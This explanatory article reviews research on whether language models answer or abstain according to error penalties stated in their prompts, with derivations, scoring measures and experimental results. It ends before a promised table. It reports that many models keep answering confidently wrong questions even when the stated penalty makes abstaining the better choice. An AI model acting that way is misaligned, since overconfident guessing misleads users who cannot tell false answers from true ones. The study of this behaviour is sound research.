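# Whether language models adjust answering and abstention to stated error penalties

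## What should a model do when wrong answers cost more?

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer factual questions fluently, but some of their answers are false, and users often cannot tell which because false answers read much like true ones. The model could instead reply "I don't know". It should do so more readily when an error could kill someone, as an invented weight limit for a lift could, than when an error would do little harm, such as an invented meaning for an acronym.

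Some researchers now state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, then vary it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Examiners have long stated such penalties to students. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among the tests that have deducted marks for wrong answers and included the rule in their instructions. A student who has read the rule can work out when a guess is worth the risk, and the same calculation can be used to judge when a model should answer or abstain.

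### One question and a scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The prompt contained no scoring rule, and they propose adding one that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a stated penalty for a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a shorter version of this rule in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Their prompt describes the model as a careful test-taker and lists +1 for a correct answer, −λ for an incorrect one and 0 for the word ABSTAIN.

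The stated penalty for a wrong answer is λ (lambda). Abstention is declining to answer, whatever words the model uses. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, so a model that declines 30 of 100 questions has 70% coverage. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions affect the score.

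The decision also depends on the model's credence, c, which is its degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the answer it would give is correct. Whether language models have credences at all is a separate, unsettled question. The derivation does not require resolving it, because it only describes what an agent with a credence would do.

Calibration is one kind of accuracy in credences. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave the standard definition in 1982. In his example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are right. Calibration alone does not determine when a model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 article describes a model that has zero calibration error even though all its answers are wrong, because it always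 gives them 0% confidence.

### The break-even credence

Suppose the model has a candidate answer with credence c. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability c and loses λ points with probability 1 − c. The expected score of answering is therefore

c − λ(1 − c) = c(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering has the higher expected score when c(1 + λ) is greater than λ, that is, when

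c > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. At the threshold, answering and abstaining have the same expected score, and papers differ on how they count a tie. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. At a penalty of 100, the highest Wang and colleagues use, the threshold is about 0.99.

In terms of odds, a model should answer when c/(1 − c), its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, exceeds λ. At λ = 3, a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, so the model should answer only if its odds of being right are better than three to one.

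With no penalty (λ = 0), the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 tries. At λ = 0 the guess scores about +0.003 points on average, slightly more than the zero for abstaining, while at λ = 1 it scores about −0.995. Ordinary accuracy scoring is the λ = 0 case, which is why Kalai and colleagues want benchmark grading to change.

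A threshold t corresponds to a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t). The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives this formula but misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The correct penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the 2026 article uses. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The error matters to anyone who copies the prompt, because a model with a credence of 0.7 should answer when the penalty is 2 but decline when the threshold is 0.75.

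### Rewarding abstention instead

An examiner can also discourage guessing by giving marks for a blank. Let abstention earn r points, with the penalty for an error still λ. Answering now has to beat r, so the condition becomes c − λ(1 − c) > r, or

c > (r + λ)/(1 + λ).

When abstaining earns nothing (r = 0), this is the earlier rule. With λ = 1, raising r from 0 to 0.25 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625. If abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, the threshold reaches 1 and answering never scores better than abstaining.

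The case with no penalty, λ = 0, deserves attention because several experiments use it. The threshold is then simply r. An abstention worth 0.75 points makes answering worthwhile above a credence of 0.75, which is the same threshold that a penalty of 3 produces. The two schemes are in fact one scheme on two scales. Write the scores for correct, abstain and wrong in that order, so that the reward scheme is (1, t, 0). Subtract t from each score to get (1 − t, 0, −t). Then divide each by 1 − t:

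(1, t, 0) → (1 − t, 0, −t) → (1, 0, −t/(1 − t)) = (1, 0, −λ).

A penalty of λ for wrong answers and a reward of t = λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining create the same incentive, because adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes which choice has the higher expected score. For example, when t = 0.75, the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are (1, 0.75, 0). Subtracting 0.75 from each gives (0.25, 0, −0.75), and multiplying by 4 gives (1, 0, −3), which is a penalty of λ = 3. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues chose the reward wording for their main experiment, saying it is simpler to understand that a model earning 75% credit for abstaining should guess when it is more than 75% sure.

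The totals differ between the two scales, which can mislead someone comparing results across papers. A policy that answers nothing scores 0 per question under the penalty scheme and t per question under the reward scheme. This is the always-abstain baseline, and a model that scores below it would have done better by abstaining on every question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives the conversion as R = t + (1 − t)U, where U is the average score with penalties and R is the average score with rewards. At t = 0.9, a shortfall of one point per question on the penalty scale becomes 0.1 points on the reward scale.

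The threshold comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and refusals in pattern recognition, the field that builds machines to sort inputs such as printed characters into classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research on such refusals. In the usual statement of Chow's rule, an error loses 1 point, a refusal loses a smaller amount k, and the machine should classify only when the probability of its best guess exceeds 1 − k. Adding 1 to each score gives (1, 1 − k, 0), which is the reward scheme with t = 1 − k. Setting k to 0.25 therefore creates the same incentive as an error penalty of 3. The recent change is that the penalty now appears in the model's input. Graders traditionally applied it only when they added up the score, so the model could not respond to it.

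### A worked example

Suppose a model is given four questions, and it assigns its best answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct. The table gives the expected score for answering each question. Abstaining always scores 0, so the model should answer wherever the expected score is positive.

| Credence | λ = 0 (t = 0) | λ = 1 (t = 0.5) | λ = 3 (t = 0.75) | λ = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
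| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| Total if it answers all four | 2.65 | 1.30 | −1.40 | −9.50 |
| Total if it follows the rule | 2.65 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The model answers three questions at λ = 1, two at λ = 3 and one at λ = 9. Following the rule scores only 0.4 points more than answering everything at λ = 1, but 10 points more at λ = 9.

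Wang and colleagues calculate that the expected loss from choosing the wrong option is (1 + λ) times the distance between the credence and the threshold. At λ = 9, answering the second question (credence 0.8, threshold 0.9) loses an expected 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, and answering the fourth loses 10 × 0.6 = 6. A model that slightly misjudges its own chances therefore loses little, because the error changes its decision only when its credence is close to the threshold.

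Applying the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for Chow's version. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A single decision therefore reveals little about a model's credence. If a model following the rule answered the second question at λ = 3 and declined it at λ = 9, an observer could infer only that its credence was between 0.75 and 0.9.

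As the penalty rises, the model also loses more correct answers for each error it avoids. The answer it gives up between λ = 1 and λ = 3 had a 60% chance of being right, and the one it gives up between λ = 3 and λ = 9 had an 80% chance. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the general pattern in Chow's analysis, in which a stricter cut-off produces more refusals and fewer errors, with diminishing returns. If a model is calibrated, its answers just at a threshold of 0.75 are right three times for every time they are wrong, so removing one more expected error means losing three correct answers. At 0.9 it means losing nine. A model should still decline more questions under a heavy penalty, even though it will withhold many correct answers.

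### What fixed credences imply

Moon calls a model "threshold-compliant" if it answers every question on which its credence is above the stated threshold and declines all the others. Experimenters cannot observe that credence directly, but if it stays fixed while the penalty changes, compliance has consequences they can check from the model's decisions alone.

Coverage cannot rise when the penalty λ increases, because a higher λ raises the threshold, and any credence below the old threshold is also below the new one. Coverage may stay the same, for instance if every credence is above 0.95 and the penalty goes from 1 to 3.

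A stricter consequence, item-level monotonicity, applies to each question separately. If the model declines a question at one penalty, it must also decline it at any higher penalty. Average coverage can hide violations of this rule. Suppose the model in the example answered the first three questions at λ = 1 and the first and fourth at λ = 3. Coverage would fall from three questions to two, as it should, but no fixed credence allows the model to decline the fourth question when the penalty for an error is one point and answer it when the penalty is three.

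A model must also make the same decisions under equivalent descriptions of the threshold. A prompt can set the same threshold by deducting 3 points for an error, giving 0.75 points for abstaining, or telling the model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If the model answers a question under one wording and declines it under another, something other than the threshold and a fixed credence is affecting its decision.

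These checks are necessary for compliance but far from sufficient, as Moon notes for the first two. A model that always answers or always abstains, whatever the penalty, passes all of them. So would a model that dropped the longest questions first as the penalty rose, regardless of its chance of being right. A model that ranked its answers perfectly but applied thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 where the prompt implies 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 would also pass.

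Compliance also doesn't guarantee a good score. An overconfident model might have a credence of 0.95 in each of its answers when only 60% are right. At λ = 3 it would answer every question and score an average of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points per question, below the 0 it would get by always abstaining. The low score comes from poor calibration, since the model's decisions follow correctly from its credences.

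The derivation depends on two assumptions. One is that the agent values points linearly, so that losing three points is exactly three times as bad as losing one. An agent that gives losses double weight would treat λ = 3 as a penalty of 6, which raises its threshold to 6/7, or about 0.86. Under the reward wording it never loses points, so if it counts losses from zero, its threshold stays at 0.75. With a credence of 0.8 in both cases, this agent would answer under the reward wording and decline under the penalty wording. An experimenter who sees only the decisions therefore knows neither the agent's credence nor the value it puts on points. Within a single wording, the coverage and item-level checks don't need the linearity assumption, because they hold for any agent that minds a larger loss more than a smaller one.

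The other assumption is that the stated threshold does not change the credence, but it might. A harsh penalty could act as a hint that the question is a trick, or could prompt longer reasoning that finds a better answer. In the second case, a model might decline at λ = 1, answer at λ = 9 and be right both times. Moon concedes that his experiments cannot rule out such shifts. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence against large ones. They asked ten models for a confidence figure with each answer, at penalties from 0.1 to 100, and the average figure hardly moved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's mean stated confidence was 0.67 at penalties of 10 or more and 0.69 across all penalties. But an average can stay steady while confidence on individual questions shifts in both directions, and Wang and colleagues caution that the confidence a model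 reports may differ from whatever probability drives its decision.

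## How can one tell whether a model is following a stated penalty?

When experimenters vary the stated penalty, they see only whether each reply is right, wrong or an abstention, and sometimes a confidence figure. They can calculate several measures from these results, but a model that ignores the penalty can score well on any one of them, so it matters which measures a paper reports.

### Abstention rate and average score

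The abstention rate is the share of questions a model declines. A model that declines 70% of questions at a penalty of λ = 3 may be reacting to the penalty, or it may decline 70% at every penalty. The change in the rate between penalties is more informative, but it doesn't show which questions the model declines.

The average score per question also takes correctness into account. At penalty λ it is

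U = (number right − λ × number wrong) / number of questions.

Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model would get 65 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. Its score depends on how many questions it declines and which ones they are.

| Questions declined | Right | Wrong | Score with penalties (U) | Score with abstention rewards (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 35 | −0.40 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.75 |
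| 60 | 36 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

With 60 right and 20 wrong, the model scores 0 (60 − 3 × 20 = 0), the same as if it had declined every question. When it declines 40 more questions, it loses 24 points by giving up 24 right answers but avoids losing 48 points on 16 wrong ones. The score rises to (36 − 12)/100 = 0.24, or 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.81 on the reward scale.

Moon writes the gain over always abstaining, on the reward scale, as coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t), where t is the threshold. In the third row this is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.75) = 0.06. A model therefore does better than always abstaining only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t.

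A score below the always-abstain baseline doesn't show whether a model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer all 100 questions at λ = 3 and get 50 right, so both score −1 per question. The first can't tell which of its answers are right, so the best it could have done was to abstain throughout and score 0. The second can tell perfectly but didn't use that information, and would have scored 0.5 per question by answering only the 50 it knew.

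Moon's main set has 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of small open models. All 12 scored below zero at this penalty. They were right on only 35–61% of questions when they had to answer every one, so he does not treat the negative scores as proof of bad decisions. A positive score doesn't prove that a model made good decisions either, because a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 by answering everything, even if it ignores the penalty.

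The size of a gain also depends on the scale, especially at high thresholds. With penalties, the model in the table can score at most 0.65 at any λ, because a perfect chooser makes no errors. With abstention rewards, the most it can gain over always abstaining is (1 − t) × 0.65, which is 0.325 at t = 0.5 and 0.065 at t = 0.9. When Moon compared two ways of choosing which questions to answer, one beat the other by 0.067 at t = 0.5 and by 0.006 at t = 0.9 on the reward scale, about a tenth as much. On the penalty scale, the same two advantages are 0.134 and 0.063, a drop of only about half.

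Wang and colleagues divide the penalty score by 1 + λ and call the result normalised utility. Since 1/(1 + λ) equals 1 − t, normalised utility is the gain over always abstaining, measured on the reward scale. Their figures are therefore in the same units as Moon's R − t.

### Comparing decisions with stated confidence

A model's average score depends on both what it knows and how it decides whether to answer. To isolate the decisions, Wang and colleagues compare them with the model's verbal confidence, the probability of being correct that it states in words or numbers. They measure policy consistency as the share of questions on which the model answers or abstains as the rule prescribes for its stated confidence.

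A model can score highly on this measure without comparing its confidence with the threshold. If it states 95% confidence in every answer and answers every question at λ = 3, it is perfectly consistent. Moon's Tulu 3 models came close to this. Their decisions matched their stated confidence on about 95% of questions because they nearly always stated confidence above the threshold and nearly always answered.

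Moon gets around this by taking the answer rate on questions where stated confidence is above the threshold and subtracting the rate on questions where it is below. A model that always answers scores 0, and one that follows the rule scores 1. The comparison needs enough questions on both sides of the threshold, and Moon requires at least 20. Two of his 12 checkpoints never met that requirement.

Policy consistency also counts every mismatch equally, whereas regret weights each one by the expected number of points lost, which is again (1 + λ) times the distance between the confidence and the threshold. At λ = 9, where the threshold is 0.9, a model that answers with a stated confidence of 0.6 loses an expected 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. A model that declines with a confidence of 0.95 gives up an expected 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points. To average regret over different penalties, Wang and colleagues then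 divide it by 1 + λ, which leaves the distances of 0.3 and 0.05.

Regret is calculated as if a model's stated confidence were accurate, so an overconfident model can have low regret and still score very badly. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest normalised regret of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, at 0.025, and GPT-5-nano had the highest, at 0.368. But GPT-5-nano had the better normalised utility, −0.688 against −0.790. Qwen's mean stated confidence was 0.935, and the confidence thresholds for answering at these penalties run from 0.91 to 0.99, so its decisions to answer counted as small errors even though most of the answers were wrong. GPT-5-nano stated 0.506 on average and usually answered anyway, and its high regret reflects that mismatch. Low regret is therefore not evidence that a model's answers are safe to use.

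### Checking which questions a model declines

Experimenters can check item-level monotonicity without a confidence figure by measuring the share of questions with at least one reversal, where the model declines at one penalty and answers at a higher one. More penalties give more opportunities for a reversal, so a share measured over five penalties is not directly comparable with one measured over three. Moon reports both, for different prompts.

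Random variation can also produce reversals. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Moon drew five replies to each of 100 questions at a single threshold from OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The five replies all answered or all abstained on only 45 of the questions. His main experiments avoid this randomness by always taking the most probable next word. Even then, a small change in the prompt may change the decision on a borderline question, so he does not treat the share of reversals as a failure rate.

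Even a model with no reversals may be declining the wrong questions. Accuracy on the answered questions doesn't reliably reveal this, because a model can raise it by answering fewer questions. Moon therefore compares policies at matched coverage, where they answer the same number of questions and differ only in which ones they answer.

One of his comparison policies uses P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when he shows it a question with its own proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. If the model declined 60 of 100 questions, the comparison policy declines the 60 with the lowest P(True). In the example above, 36 of the model's 40 answers were right. If 38 of the 40 answers with the highest P(True) were right, the model would have had useful information about its own accuracy that its decisions did not reflect. At λ = 3, using that information would raise its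 score by 8 points over the 100 questions.

Moon's "selection regret" measures the difference in correct answers needlessly withheld. Here the model withheld 65 − 36 = 29 correct answers and the P(True) policy withheld 65 − 38 = 27, so the selection regret is (29 − 27)/60, or about 0.03.

Matching coverage, by design, does not test how many questions the model should answer. A model that declined the same 60 questions at every penalty could still score perfectly. The comparison also requires an answer to each question the model declined, so the experimenter has to ask again and forbid abstention, and the model may not give the answer it would otherwise have given. This affected Moon's results considerably. His average selection regret against P(True) was 0.068. It fell to 0.013 when he kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the instruction never to abstain,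 and rose to 0.148 when he graded the answers the model had given under the scoring rule.

### One score for all penalties

Scores and regrets depend on which penalty the experimenter picks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which averages over all penalties. A hypothetical user with threshold t accepts the answer whenever the model's stated confidence, s, is at least t, and is scored under the penalty scheme with λ = t/(1 − t). BAS is the average of these scores over every t between 0 and 1, weighted equally.

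The user accepts the answer at all thresholds up to s, so a right answer earns

∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s,

and a wrong one earns

∫₀ˢ −t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.8 and a wrong one loses about 0.81. At 0.99, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses about 3.62.

If a model states probability s of being right and the true probability is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest at s = p, where the slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero. A model therefore scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper.

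Log loss, a better-known proper rule, assigns a loss of −ln s to a right answer and −ln(1 − s) to a wrong one, so it treats underconfidence and overconfidence symmetrically. A right answer with 1% confidence and a wrong answer with 99% confidence both receive a loss of about 4.6. Under BAS, the first scores 0.01 and the second scores −3.62. Understating confidence lowers a model's BAS score by at most one point per question, while overstating it can lower the score without limit.

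The two rules give similar results in practice. Wu and colleagues found them highly correlated across twelve models and three sets of questions, because current models rarely understate their confidence. BAS adds more information when used alongside measures of average calibration. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and the medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same calibration error, about 68 percentage points, but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, respectively. Llama had given more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

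*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper that applies BAS to AI agents, points out a drawback of this sensitivity: a single wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. A wrong answer at exactly 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so an evaluator has to cap the confidence, and the cap then determines the penalty for that answer. The penalty is 3.6 points with a cap of 0.99 and 8.2 points with a cap of 0.9999.

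The loss is unlimited because it is averaged on the penalty scale. On the reward scale, accepting an answer gains 1 − t over abstaining if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer gains s − s²/2 and a wrong one loses s²/2, so an error loses at most half a point. Apart from a fixed bonus for each right answer, this is half the Brier score with its sign reversed. The Brier score, also a proper rule, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

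Equal weighting also gives penalties above 9 only a tenth of the total weight, since they correspond to thresholds between 0.9 and 1. Wu and colleagues show that the rule stays proper if an evaluator puts more weight on high thresholds. Whatever the weights, the evaluator applies the thresholds to the model's stated confidence, so the model never has to decide how to respond to a penalty. BAS therefore measures whether the confidence could support good decisions, and a model that ignores every penalty in its prompt can still do well on it.

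### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Measuring the model's own decisions requires sorting its replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This can be hard because a model may discuss a question at length without answering it or saying "I don't know". Moon's main grader is another language model, Qwen3-30B, which counts a reply as an abstention if it finds no attempt at an answer. He also tried a fixed rule that checks the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure".

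With a stated threshold of 0.75, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence and were also counted as abstentions by Qwen3. Qwen3 counted another 7.7% as abstentions although their first sentences did not declare one. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were undeclared in this way. Some of these undeclared abstentions were replies that had reached the length limit, including about a quarter of those from the released version of OLMo 3.

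The choice of grader can change a model's score substantially. Among 1,000 replies from that version of OLMo 3, Qwen3 counted 143 as abstentions that the phrase rule counted as answers, and 64 as answers that the phrase rule counted as abstentions. The model's average score was −0.23 with Qwen3's grades and −0.54 on a score that used the phrase rule. Moon attributes 0.27 of this 0.31 difference to how abstentions were coded alone.

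To see which grader was more accurate, Moon labelled 300 replies himself without knowing which model had produced them or how the graders had judged them. A Claude model independently labelled the same replies and agreed with him on 97.3% of them. Moon then settled the eight disagreements. The table gives each grader's agreement with the final labels, and its second column covers replies on which Qwen3 and the phrase rule disagreed.

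| Grader | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Phrase rule | 83.8% | 10.0% |

On a larger sample of about 3,300 replies, the two language models agreed 97.5% of the time on whether a reply was an abstention. When both treated a reply as an attempt, they agreed 98.2% of the time on whether it was correct.

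Under the phrase rule, all 12 checkpoints still scored below the always-abstain baseline, but two of Moon's other conclusions did not hold. With Qwen3's grades, the models answered 6.2 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold. Under the phrase rule, they answered 3.2 points less often. The second conclusion concerned a comparison with a signal that Moon obtained by asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer. With Qwen3's grades, there was no sign that the models withheld more correct answers than this signal would have, but the phrase rule gave a selection regret of 0.17. Only four checkpoints had enough abstentions under the phrase rule for that calculation, and the figure for the same four with Qwen3's grades was 0.002.

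The audit supports Qwen3's version of both results, but Moon did not run gpt-oss-20b on every reply, so it is unknown whether the two more accurate graders would lead to the same conclusions. He nearly eliminated the coding problem by telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Qwen3 and the phrase rule then disagreed about abstention on only 0.4% of replies. But that instruction also made the models abstain far more often, so it changed the behaviour he was trying to measure.

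## Do models abstain more often as the stated penalty rises?

Five groups of researchers have varied the stated penalty and counted how often models abstain, and their results disagree. In a 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues found that four leading commercial models abstained more as the penalty rose. Two other groups found that abstention hardly changed, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. In the remaining results, models from 2024 responded weakly and small open models abstained slightly less. The newest models named in any of these tests came out in late 2025, so the results may not hold for models released since then.

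### Little abstention at any penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 of the most capable models of the time on GSM8K (school maths word problems), MedQA (medical licensing exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology). In the prompt, they stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed the model to abstain and told it to maximise its expected score. A control version of the prompt stated no penalty.

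As λ rises from 1 to 100, the correctness threshold climbs from 0.5 to 0.99, yet the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers stayed about the same over that range, and scores soon fell below the always-abstain baseline. Mohamadi and colleagues report typical error rates above 10%. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong scores 0.8 points per question at λ = 1 and 0.4 at λ = 5, but −1.6 at λ = 25 and −9.1 at λ = 100.

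In January 2026, Wang and colleagues similarly found that penalties from 0.1 to 100 had little effect on how often models abstained on Humanity's Last Exam. They also tested models on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. One version of their prompt asked only for a decision, and another also asked for a confidence figure.

For some of the models, the scores imply a high minimum share of questions answered. Normalised utility equals coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t), so it can't fall below −t × coverage, and t is at most 0.99 in this experiment. Gemma 3n, a small open Google model, averaged −0.862 on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, so it must have answered at least 87% of the questions. The minimum is 86% for GPT-4.1-mini and 85% for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher, so its minimum is only 52%, which leaves more uncertainty about how often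 it abstained.

Wang and colleagues also found that policy consistency, the match between a model's decisions and its stated confidence, was high at penalties up to 5 and dropped abruptly at 10 and above. They interpret the drop as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a model that answers every question would produce it too. The confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.83 at λ = 5 to 0.91 at λ = 10, and five of the ten models had a mean stated confidence between those values. For these models, the rule switches from "answer" to "abstain" on many questions at once, so consistency falls sharply if the model keeps answering.

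### When flat abstention is rational

A model's abstention rate can stay flat even if the model takes the penalty into account. If a model has a credence of 0.97 in an answer, it should still give that answer at λ = 25, where the threshold for answering is 25/26, or about 0.96. On easy questions, most credences may be this high.

How abstention should change as the penalty rises depends on the spread of a model's credences as well as their average. Suppose one model has a credence of 0.97 in each of 100 answers, and another has a credence of 0.999 in 90 answers and 0.7 in the other ten. If both are calibrated, each gets about 97 right, but under the rule they should start abstaining at different penalties.

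| Penalty (λ) | Threshold (t) | Abstentions if every credence is 0.97 | Abstentions if 90 are 0.999 and 10 are 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 10 |

The first model should answer everything up to λ = 25 and nothing at λ = 100. The second should drop its ten doubtful answers by λ = 5 and then make no further changes. An experimenter who saw only the last three rows for the second model might wrongly conclude that it was insensitive to the penalty.

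This defence has a limit, because a calibrated model that makes many errors must have some low credences. If it would get 10% of the questions wrong by answering them all, its average credence is 0.9. At λ = 100 it should answer only when its credence is above 0.99, so it can answer at most 0.9/0.99 of the questions, or about 91%, and must decline at least 9%. At λ = 25 it must decline at least 6%. The error and abstention rates that Mohamadi and colleagues describe as typical therefore mean that the models were overconfident, did not apply the threshold, or both.

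Overconfidence alone poorly explains why some models abstained too rarely on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-nano's mean stated confidence was only about 0.5 when the threshold was above 0.9, and its decisions matched the rule on just 19% of questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 in "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before replying, stated 0.76 on average and matched the rule on 12%. If their stated confidence is even roughly the confidence they acted on, these models should have abstained on most of the questions.

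### A weak response in models from 2024

An earlier paper, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, March 2025), tested two sizes each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on MedQA, GPQA and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. (This is not the Wu team that proposed BAS.) Every question had four options. The prompt listed the points for a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a refusal, and included an instruction to score as high as possible. The model reasoned before replying with A, B, C or D, or with N to refuse.

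Wu and colleagues varied the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Dividing both by the reward converts their scoring to the λ scale. The table gives the average scores of the six models on GPQA, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt.

| Points for right / wrong | Equivalent λ | Threshold (t) | Score without the rule | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / −1 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.410 | 0.400 |
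| 4 / −1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| 1 / −4 | 4 | 0.80 | −1.593 | −1.519 |
| 1 / −8 | 8 | 0.89 | −3.661 | −3.471 |

With a penalty of 8 points per wrong answer (λ = 8), stating the scoring rule raised the average score by 0.19 points per question. A model would gain the same amount by replacing about 2.4 wrong answers per 100 questions with refusals. Always refusing would have raised the score by 3.66 points per question.

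These scores also give a rough upper limit on how often the models refused. If a model is at least as accurate on the questions it still answers as it was without the rule, refusing a given percentage of questions must move a negative score at least that percentage closer to zero. GPT-4o's score at λ = 8 rose from −3.336 to −3.210, which is 3.8% closer to zero, so it refused at most about 4% of the questions. The highest limit among the six models is 13%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

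The models departed from the rule by refusing too rarely in some conditions and too often in others. In an extra condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always at least as good as answering, but the models refused only 6–42% of GPQA questions. At the two low penalties, they should never have refused, because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, which is above both thresholds. They still refused some questions, even when a wrong answer carried no penalty. Moon summarises the overall pattern as more refusals at higher penalties, but fewer than would maximise the score.

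An inability to recognise a bad bet does not seem to explain the failure. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused it 93–99% of the time in the condition where a right answer earned nothing.

### A clearer rise in four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 article used SimpleQA, whose questions are not multiple-choice. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions for rerunning their code, four models answered all 4,326 questions twice at each penalty (0, 1, 3 and 9), and GPT-4.1 graded the replies. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of GPT-5, which the instructions list as GPT-5.2 but Moon calls GPT-5 when he quotes the results.

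According to Moon, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The increase was too small to bring their scores up to zero, the always-abstain baseline, at the two higher penalties. The last column of the table follows from the scores. For example, a model that scores −1.50 per question at λ = 9 must have got at least 1.50/9 of all the questions wrong, and more if it got any right.

| Model | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 9 | Minimum share of questions wrong at λ = 9 |
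|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 15% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 11% |

Gemini 3 Pro almost broke even at λ = 3, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was not quite 75%. At λ = 9 it needed 90% accuracy to break even and fell well short. It responded to the penalty, but weakly, since it should have abstained on many more of the questions where its answers were doubtful.

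### A slight fall in small open models

Moon used the same wording as Kalai and colleagues, but on open models far smaller than the commercial ones. His 12 main checkpoints come from OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B (7B means 7 billion parameters). He tested each family at three stages: after training on example replies, after training on preferences between replies, and as released. He also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

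The main set has 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from well known to obscure. The table covers the 500 of these on which Moon compared prompts with and without a scoring rule. It shows the percentage that the released models declined and the average for all 12 main checkpoints.

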